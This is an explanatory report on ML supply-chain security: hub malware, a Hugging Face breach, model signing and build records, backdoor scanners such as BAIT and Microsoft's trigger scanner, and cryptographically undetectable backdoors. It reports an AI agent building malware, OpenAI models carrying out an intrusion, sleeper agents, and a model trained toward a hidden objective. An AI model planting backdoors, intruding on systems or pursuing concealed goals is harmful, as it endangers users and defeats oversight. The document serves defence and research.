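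Removals also affect the count. JFrog found another group of malicious repositories two days before Düzgün's scan, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 the same day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts how JFrog found that a new account had uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model, and concluded that an AI agent had built and tested it. Nobody has identified the person who was directing the agent.

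The fake model tried to run its code through custom program files, pickle files and the chat template. By default, PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files, and the transformers library blocks the template attack. Some other servers process templates without that protection. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model with no weight files for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. JFrog found no sign that either model had collected data from a real victim.

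At the end of November, JFrog found at least 201 model repositories that were either empty or contained fake pages. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes them as part of a campaign that also used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages for trying out models) to lead Roblox players to malware on another site. Counting these repositories as malicious models would give a far higher rate than Düzgün found, although none of them contained a tampered model.

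The attackers in these incidents used scripts, program files, templates and commands, not learned backdoors. Researchers created the learned backdoors in the experiments on poisoning and fine-tuning. An attacker who wants passwords has little need for a learned backdoor while a script still works. But the incidents can't show that deployed models are free of learned backdoors, because scans for malicious code and templates don't test how the weights behave.

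### Breaches of shared platforms

An intruder who breaks into a hub or a training service could alter models that customers already trust. Hugging Face disclosed a serious breach in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. One was a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset, and the other was a template in the dataset's configuration.

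The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of machines, as Zaban and Shani recount. OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had been evaluating with deliberately reduced safeguards. The same kind of attack could threaten a training provider, because its machines also have to process files from customers it doesn't know.

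Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said it had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. The statement about models is weaker than the one about packages, because tampering can happen without a company finding evidence of it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises companies to back up model weights as carefully as databases. Companies can also compare their current files with a backup from before a breach to check for changes.

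Verma and Patel list an earlier investigation in which the security company Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak isolation on Hugging Face's platform. The findings don't show that anyone had used these weaknesses to alter a model. Verma and Patel also mention a 2022 attack in which a malicious package took the name of a PyTorch component, torchtriton, and sent data from PyTorch users' computers to the attacker. An honest training provider that installed the package could have exposed its customers' data even if the model it delivered had no faults.

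### Hashes in the Caffe Model Zoo

If an intruder replaces a model's weights, a customer can detect the change by comparing the file's hash with one recorded earlier. This works only if publishers provide hashes and customers check them. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined whether this happened in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models. The Zoo offered 39 models, mostly for recognising images. A typical listing gave a download address and a hash of the weights, and Caffe's own download script checked the hash correctly.

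However, 22 of the listings had no hash. For another model, Network in Network, the published hash did not match the file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the weights and forgotten to change the hash. The mistake was probably innocent, but users who did not notice it would probably have missed an attack as well.

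A correct hash would not have been enough either, because the Zoo's list of models was a wiki, and an attacker could have edited it to point to a backdoored model with its own valid hash. For the same reason, a customer learns little from a hash that a hub calculates after an intruder has replaced the file. The customer needs to get the hash from a source the attacker does not control.

### How a publisher signs a model

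A digital signature ties the hashes to a particular publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, provides a tool for signing models.

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file in the model's folder. This should include the configuration, chat template and program files as well as the weights.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest, so that one signature can cover a model stored in many files.
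3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. It can use a key it already holds, or log in to a public service called Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate linking a temporary key to the publisher's account. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log, where the publisher can look for signatures that someone else has made in its name.
4. The publisher distributes the signature and manifest with the model.
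5. The customer's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If anyone has changed a file since the signing, its hash will no longer match.
6. The software checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the publisher the customer expected.

The last check is easy to get wrong. Open-OSS could have signed its fake Privacy Filter, and the signature would have been valid for Open-OSS. The customer has to know in advance that the real model comes from OpenAI and tell the software to accept only OpenAI's signature.

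A signature also covers only the files in the manifest. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public web page, so the attacker could change the malware without changing any file on Hugging Face, and every hash would still have matched.

People often compress a model or convert it to another format, such as GGUF. The new file has a different hash, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. The customer must either trust whoever converted the model or download the signed original and convert it themselves.

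Signing would be most useful in a breach like the one at Hugging Face. An intruder with access to the hub's storage can replace a file, but can't sign the replacement as the publisher without also stealing the publisher's key or taking over the publisher's signing account.

Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that model hubs require signatures. Years later, Verma and Patel wrote that publishers rarely sign models and customers rarely enforce hash checks. Some signatures don't cover the weights or the software the model depends on.

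### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose an employee of a company that makes a road-sign model plants the sticky-note backdoor by adding mislabelled photographs to the training data. The finished model passes the company's accuracy test, and the company signs it.

A customer downloads the model and confirms that the signature belongs to the company and that all the hashes match the manifest. These checks correctly show that the customer has received exactly the file the company released. The model still classifies a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed limit sign, because the backdoor was already in the file when the company signed it.

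If the employee had instead replaced the weights after the company signed them, the new file would not match the manifest. A signature can therefore expose tampering between the publisher and the customer, but it does not show what happened before the signing. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the customer can use the signature to show which file it received and who signed it, and other customers can use the hash to check whether they have the same file.

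### Build records

A build record covers part of what happened before the file was signed. The best-known format for ordinary software comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a set of standards for recording how a file was produced. The table shows how the format's main parts could apply to a training run.

| Part of the record | For ordinary software | For a training run |
|---|---|---|
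| Output | Hash of the finished program | Hashes of the weight files |
| Build definition | Build script and options | Training program, number of epochs, learning rate and other settings |
| Dependencies | Source code and libraries | Dataset, base model, training code and libraries |
| Builder | Service that ran the build | Provider's training platform |
| Run details | Job number, start and finish times | The same, possibly with the training log |

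SLSA's build levels indicate how hard the build record is to falsify. At level 1, a record exists, but anyone involved could have written it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates jobs from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the customer's build steps.

For the road-sign model, a record with a hash of the training data could reveal the employee's extra photographs if someone compared that hash with the hash of the dataset the company had approved. The comparison works only if the employee can't alter the software that writes the record.

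A customer who distrusts the whole provider gets much less from SLSA, even at level 3. The levels are meant to stop a build service's users from forging its records, and they assume the service itself is honest. In training-as-a-service, the provider both runs the job and signs the record, so it could list the customer's dataset while training on another. Attestation by secure hardware can support the record with evidence that the provider doesn't write.

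### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have sections for AI models. Verma and Patel say that SPDX's AI profile covers the model's name, version and authors, the origin and licences of its datasets, and the software it depends on. CycloneDX can include a model card, which describes the model's task, design, training datasets, test results and known limitations.

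These lists are most useful when someone discovers a problem in a component. After Zafran published its findings, for example, a company with good records could have searched them for every system that used a version of diffusers older than 0.38.0. It could also search for models trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned.

Verma and Patel propose a Model Artifact Trust Standard, under which the lists would also include hashes of the weights, a history of each round of fine-tuning, and results of tests for hidden triggers. The results would show a customer which tests the supplier had tried, although a test for one trigger gives little information about others.

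The supplier writes the list, and a false entry looks the same as a true one. A signature shows who made the claim but does not prove that it is true. However, the customer can look in the weights for evidence of some claims about a model's origin.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

Matching hashes identify exact copies, but even one step of fine-tuning changes the hash. Statistical tests can still detect that two models are related, because fine-tuning usually leaves a model much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model.

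One kind of test for whether one model was derived from another compares the order of their neurons. Rearranging the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change a model's answers, so there is no reason to expect two models that started from different random weights to have similar neurons in the same positions. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

To run the test, the customer compares the neurons at matching positions in the two models and calculates an overall similarity score, s. The customer then shuffles the neurons of one model many times and recalculates the score after each shuffle:

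p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least s) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles reaches s, p is 1/1,000, so two unrelated models would produce such a result at most about once in 1,000 tests. The calculation assumes that unrelated models start from separate random weights. Two models that start from the same random weights might appear related even if neither is a fine-tuned version of the other.

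A supplier who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its neurons before publishing it. A customer can check for this by matching each neuron in the supplied model to the most similar one in the suspected original. The customer does this twice, comparing a different set of the neurons' connections each time. If the models are unrelated, the two sets of matches should have little in common, since two random pairings of 4,096 neurons share only one pair on average. If they share thousands of pairs, the models are almost certainly related.

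These tests need the weights of both models, so a customer with only an endpoint can't use them. They also don't detect distillation, since a student model trained on a teacher's answers doesn't have to share any of the teacher's weights. A similarity score doesn't show which model came first, and a copy with a backdoor will look as closely related to the original as one without.

Even so, knowing a model's parent can make other checks possible. For example, the tampered Phi-2 that Gloaguen and colleagues built scored noticeably worse than the original on school science questions. If an attacker presented such a model as new, a customer who used a test to link it to Phi-2 would know which original to compare it with.

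## Inspecting a finished model for backdoors

A customer can learn something about a model's history from a signature or a similarity test. A customer who has only the delivered model, without the training data, the log or any example of the trigger, has to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

Researchers have tried three approaches to detecting backdoors in a finished model. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Model classification compares the model's weights or responses with those of clean and backdoored models. Activation analysis examines the model's internal values while it processes an input. Most of these methods need the weight files, so a customer who can only query the model through an endpoint can use few of them.

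### Reconstructing a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known way to reconstruct triggers in image classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor lets a much smaller change to an image produce the wrong label. For example, someone would have to alter much of each picture to make a clean model classify every road sign as a speed-limit sign, but a small sticker is enough in a backdoored model.

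For each class c, the software looks for a pattern p and a mask m. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, which determines how far the pattern replaces that pixel in an image x:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The software then adjusts m and p to minimise

average loss when the model's answer to x′ should be c + λ × sum of the values in m

The first term is low when the pattern makes the model output c, whatever the original image showed. The second term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the balance between them.

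The search nearly always finds a pattern, because a large enough one can make any model give almost any answer. The customer therefore compares the sizes of the patterns. The table uses invented sizes for a model with five classes, one of which has a backdoor.

| Class | Pixels the pattern must change | Distance from the median of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 66 | 2 |
| Speed limit | 12 | 52 |
| Yield | 60 | 4 |
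| No entry | 70 | 6 |
| Warning | 64 | 0 |

The median of the distances is 4. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so the score for "speed limit" is

52 / (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 8.8

The usual threshold is 2, and no other class scores much above 1. The customer can then paste the 12-pixel pattern onto new photographs and check whether the model misclassifies them.

This example assumes that the trigger works on every kind of sign. If it affects only stop signs, the customer must search each pair of classes separately. That takes 20 searches for five classes and 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that searches for a fixed pattern miss triggers that change the style of the whole image. Hong and colleagues found that an attacker who edits the weights by hand can avoid many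 of the signs that detection methods rely on, because those methods are designed for models trained on poisoned data.

Clean models can cause false alarms. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, found that models can develop weaknesses without an attacker by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls these "natural" Trojans and warns that attackers may be able to exploit them. A small pattern that reliably changes a model's answer is therefore a real weakness, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

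### Learning to recognise backdoored models

A defender can also train many reference models, plant backdoors in some of them, and train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their weights. Scanning is then fast because the defender doesn't have to run the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models when the defender had a set of reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

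A customer would also have to pay for 200 training runs to get 200 reference models for a large language model, and any backdoors planted in those models might not resemble the attacker's.

Other classifiers use the models' responses to chosen inputs, but they can fail on an unfamiliar design, as one did in the BadBone experiments. The TrojAI teams found the same problem on a larger scale. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took a lot of work.

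### Reading internal activations

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method that groups training examples by the activations they produce. Poisoned and ordinary examples with the same label tend to form separate groups, because the model uses different features to assign that label. The method is more useful to a developer who still has the training data than to a customer who never received it.

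For language models, researchers have used probes, which are simple formulas that turn a set of activations into a score. A linear probe might calculate

score = v · h

where h is the list of activations for the current input and v is the difference between the activations for two contrasting statements. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that such probes detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even with generic statements that gave no hint of the trigger.

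A probe of this kind can detect the trigger only once it appears, so the customer has to run the probe while the model is in use. According to the same analysis, the result may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor trained to avoid the probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined what happens inside a model when a trigger appears, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch. The researchers knew the trigger, but a customer would not.

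Knowing the harmful behaviour may not be enough to find the trigger either. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and used a model's internals to look for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Why language models are harder to scan

An image classifier has a fixed list of answers, so the software can try each one. A language model can produce any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaMA2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A harmful sentence of seven tokens could be any of

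32,000^7 ≈ 3.4 × 10^31

sequences. The trigger is unknown as well. If it has five tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10^22 possibilities, and testing a million of them per second would take about a billion years.

Searching for a backdoor trigger is harder in text than in images because software can't change a word slightly and check whether the loss falls, as it can with a pixel's brightness. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B and used four existing search methods to try to recover both the trigger and its output. After 1,000 updates, all four were stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

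Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a model more likely to classify a review as positive. A scanner has to exclude such words.

### Looking for the harmful output

BAIT searches for the sentence that the attacker wants the model to produce, not for the trigger. Language models learn to predict each token from those before it, so a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns to continue that sentence from its opening. If few normal answers begin the same way, the first token may be enough to make the model complete the sentence without the trigger.

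The scanner takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token. It then extends the answers with the tokens that are most probable on average across all 20 prompts. The continuations should normally depend on the prompts, but if the first token begins the attacker's sentence, the model keeps predicting that sentence. The scanner repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the average probability along any sequence exceeds 0.9.

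Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so the BAIT scanner sometimes has to look ahead. In one backdoored model, the attacker's sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability of "have" was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are". But the most likely continuation after "have" had a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.17 after "are", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the sentence.

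Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main group of 122, the published scores imply that it missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including versions of LLaMA with 70 billion weights. Average scan times for these larger models ranged from 53 to 95 minutes.

BAIT does not need the model's weights. It found backdoors that the researchers had planted in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, even though the interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. A customer whose endpoint returns only finished text could not use BAIT.

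An attacker who knows about BAIT can train a model not to complete the harmful sentence unless the trigger is present. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this training lowered BAIT's score below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40% of the training examples. The model then kept only 67% of its original score on ordinary tasks and produced the harmful output on about 9% of prompts without the trigger. A customer would have a good chance of noticing either problem.

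BAIT also depends on the attacker wanting much the same output each time. A backdoor that inserts varied security flaws into code has no single sentence for BAIT to find. In *MetaBackdoor*, BAIT did not detect backdoors triggered by input length, although it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

### Recovering triggers from the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that recovers the backdoor trigger itself. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples.

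1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 combinations of settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from the model's reaction.
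4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

and a low value is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models handle the trigger almost separately, so this term is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. The last term falls because the usual answer becomes less likely.

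They tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase in 41 of them and insecure code in the other six. They also tested BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan, another 2025 scanner, checks how easily a model picks up a practice backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Scanner and test | Backdoored models detected | False alarms | What the scanner needs |
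|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, its developers' main test | All but one | One | Token probabilities and a fixed harmful output |
| BAIT, Microsoft's test | 43% to 92%, depending on the type of model; it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth type | Not given | As above |
| ICLScan, Microsoft's test | 0% to 67%, depending on the type of model | Not given | Knowledge of the harmful output |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed phrase | 36 of 41 | None on 13 clean models | Weights |
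| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 | None on 13 clean models | Weights |

BAIT did worse in Microsoft's test partly because it often selected a harmless sentence that scored higher than the attacker's sentence. Both teams tested their own scanner mainly on backdoors they had planted themselves, so neither comparison is independent.

The Microsoft scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. This makes backdoors easier to detect, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

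The training data also made the backdoors easier for the scanner to find. In the fixed-phrase experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, so the model had about 1,300 chances to memorise the trigger. The fine-tuning attacks by Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples. The scanner's designers also used different settings for the two kinds of backdoor, and in the final step they measured repeated answers for one and security flaws for the other. A customer who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect would have to try several such measures.

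One outside experiment suggests that a model's memory is less helpful for finding a backdoor when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the full procedure, which uses many more settings.

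### TrojAI's competitions and blind audits

TrojAI gave researchers a tougher test of their detectors than models they had built themselves. Teams submitted detectors, and the US standards institute NIST and other evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and went on to text models, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, by 2024, large language models. Reese and colleagues found that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it took much more computation than weight analysis.

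BAIT came first in a language-model round with a perfect score, yet Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The test conditions help reconcile these results. Shen and colleagues report results on 12 models from that round, all versions of LLaMA2-7B, and the triggers and harmful outputs were fixed sentences. Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

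In a blind audit, investigators get a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to exploit known errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not.

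A customer who can only query a model through an endpoint is in much the same position as the fourth team. A customer who has downloaded the weights is better off, but usually lacks the training data that the successful teams could search. The hidden goal also affected ordinary answers, so it left more evidence than a backdoor that stays inactive until a rare trigger appears.

The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle closer to the customer's problem. It planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and gave participants the weights and access to the activations. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the participant zxsimon recalls first having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, which didn't quite work.

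### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Suppose a hub has 1 million models, 10 of which contain backdoors. A scanner detects 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented because nobody knows how common learned backdoors are; the scans of Hugging Face looked for malicious code and templates.

The scanner would correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag about 10,000:

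9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 9 in every million clean models.

Published tests are far too small to show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 9 per million. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 13. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 9 per million, researchers would have to scan about 330,000 clean models without a false alarm.

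The same scanner is more useful to a customer who already has reason to suspect a backdoor. If the chance of a backdoor is 1 in 100 before the scan, an alarm raises it to about 48%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. The 0.1% figure applies only to the kinds of backdoor that the scanner detects 90% of the time.

Customers can also follow up an alarm more easily if the scanner supplies a trigger, because they can try it on the model and see what happens. A classifier that only gives the weights a suspicious score doesn't provide a trigger to test.

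### Removing a backdoor

A customer whose model fails a scan can discard it or try to repair it. Gao and colleagues distinguish repairs made after a scan from blind removal, in which the customer treats a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Repairs after a scan are usually more efficient. For example, if the scan has recovered the trigger, the customer can add the trigger to ordinary examples, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

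Without the trigger, the customer has three main options:

- **Pruning:** The customer runs clean inputs through the model and removes neurons that rarely respond. Backdoor neurons are often among them, but so are neurons that the model needs for unusual legitimate inputs.
- **Further training:** The customer fine-tunes the model on clean data. This may hardly change neurons that respond only to the trigger.
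- **Distillation:** The customer trains a new model on the suspect model's answers to clean inputs. The new model is unlikely to see the trigger, but it may be less accurate than the original, and training it costs more than fine-tuning.

Trying to remove a backdoor can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on clean inputs, as pruning did in the BadBone experiments, and the backdoor may still remain.

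Safety training can make backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note happened with adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*. A more recent variant, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activations to bring out bad behaviour, then trains against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this improved backdoor removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

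Reese and colleagues still consider removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. The customer also cannot directly measure whether removal worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger. Even if a reconstructed trigger stops working, another version of it may still activate the backdoor. If the customer can identify the original model and get a trustworthy copy, it may be better to fine-tune that copy from the beginning.

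## Backdoors that testing cannot find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any scanner in a practical amount of time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to build such a backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model reads the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. It does well when the bank tests it on data it kept back. But Snoogle can turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and it secretly sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service.

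The sticky note on the stop sign was a fixed trigger that anyone could copy. Snoogle instead uses a secret key to work out a small change to any application.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training program, which produces a model h, with a dishonest one, which produces a model h′ and a key. A detector is any program that examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a practical amount of time, the difference

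P(detector answers "backdoored" for h′) − P(detector answers "backdoored" for h)

is negligible. A practical running time is one that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number such as the length of the key. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any similar fraction. A detector that flags 95% of backdoored models must therefore flag almost 95% of clean ones too.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish black-box testers, who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, from white-box testers, who can also read every weight. Hiding a backdoor from a white-box tester is much harder. In both cases, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, or an ordinary accuracy test would tell them apart.

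### A backdoor that checks a signature

A simple version of the attack uses a checksum. The trainer divides the input's numbers into n groups and picks a secret pattern of n odds and evens. The trainer then adds neurons that count the non-negative numbers in each group and override the model's answer if the counts match the pattern. With 100 groups, the chance that a given input matches is about 1 in 10^30, but the trainer can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who reads the weights can find the pattern and use it.

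Goldwasser and colleagues fix this by replacing the checksum with a digital signature, the same tool publishers use to sign model files. A private key makes signatures, and a public key checks them.

1. Snoogle trains an honest model h and generates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a component that contains the public key and reads each input in three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and a string σ stored in minor details.
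3. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the component makes the model give the answer y. Otherwise, the model gives h's answer.
4. To clean an application, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Forgery is impractical even for someone who has seen many valid signatures, so an applicant who buys one cleaned profile can't use it to clean another. A scanner that searches for a trigger, like those for image and language models, would also have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

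The input needs enough room for the signature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bit of 0.3% of them. A loan form with five fields has much less room.

This construction works on any model, but it hides the backdoor only from a black-box tester. A white-box tester, who can read the weights, may notice the added component, especially if the customer specified the network's design. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep and look fairly natural, but they don't prove that a white-box tester would miss them. Even a tester who found the component couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

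### A backdoor in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from a tester who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues use a training method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights the program draws at random and never changes. Hidden neuron i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The program trains only the output weights wᵢ. The model answers yes or no according to the sign of

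w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

A dishonest trainer runs this program as agreed, on the customer's own data, but tampers with the random numbers. It picks a secret list k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, and so the sign of the model's answer. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the neuron's value is cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, the value for x + k is cos(2π × 3.6) ≈ −0.81.

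A tester who knew k could spot this immediately, but one without k has to tell the doctored lists from ordinary random ones. Bruna and colleagues showed in 2021 that a closely related task is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, and base new encryption systems on that belief.

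If someone had a detector for the backdoored models, they could take lists of unknown origin, use them as hidden weights, train the output layer and run the detector on the result. This would tell them whether the lists were doctored, which is impractical under the assumption.

Inspecting the data, the code or the random numbers therefore doesn't help the customer. The drawback for the attacker is that the same k works on every input, so an applicant who subtracts the original application from the cleaned one learns k and can clean anyone's profile.

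A smaller trigger also weakens the guarantee that the backdoor is hard to detect. With 10,000 inputs, the attacker can choose a k that changes only about 100 of them, but the lattice problem that protects the backdoor then has only about 100 dimensions, and lattice problems are easier in fewer dimensions. The theorem describes how the difficulty of detection grows with the size of the model, but doesn't give the time needed for a model of any particular size.

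Goldwasser and colleagues also adapt the method to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative values. That version relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

### Certificates of robustness

These backdoors also limit what a customer can learn from a certificate that a model resists small input changes. Even if a training method produces models with no adversarial examples when used honestly, a dishonest trainer with an undetectable backdoor for that method can produce a model that looks the same but in which a small change to any input flips the answer. Any practical test that certifies the honest model will certify the backdoored one almost as often, so the test can avoid false certificates only by rejecting honest models too.

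This argument applies to every certificate that relies on queries alone, because the signature backdoor works with every training method, including future ones. For certificates that rely on reading the weights, the proof covers only the random-feature networks, but it holds even if the trainer uses a robust method for the output layer. A customer can still modify the delivered model to make it more robust instead of certifying it as is.

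### Large networks and obfuscation

Neither proof covers the usual case of a customer who can read the weights of a large network trained by gradient descent. The signature backdoor may be visible in the weights. The random-feature backdoor needs hidden-layer weights that stay at their starting values, but ordinary training changes them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive gradient descent.

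The proofs also don't cover ordinary poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made with poisoned data are probably detectable, because statistical methods can pick up their traces. The scanners mostly found backdoors that researchers had planted with poisoned examples, so their successes don't contradict the theorems.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, but only if the provider obfuscates its models before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand the code. An honest provider might do this to protect its design or training data.

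The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no one can tell their obfuscated versions apart in practical time. The provider converts its network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest provider adds the backdoor just before the obfuscation.

The 2022 paper considered obfuscation but judged its guarantee too weak for this purpose. The guarantee covers only programs that always give identical outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to an honest model and a backdoored one, which differ on some inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short seed into a random-looking string twice as long. Their backdoor feeds part of the input to the generator and activates if the result equals a stored string r.

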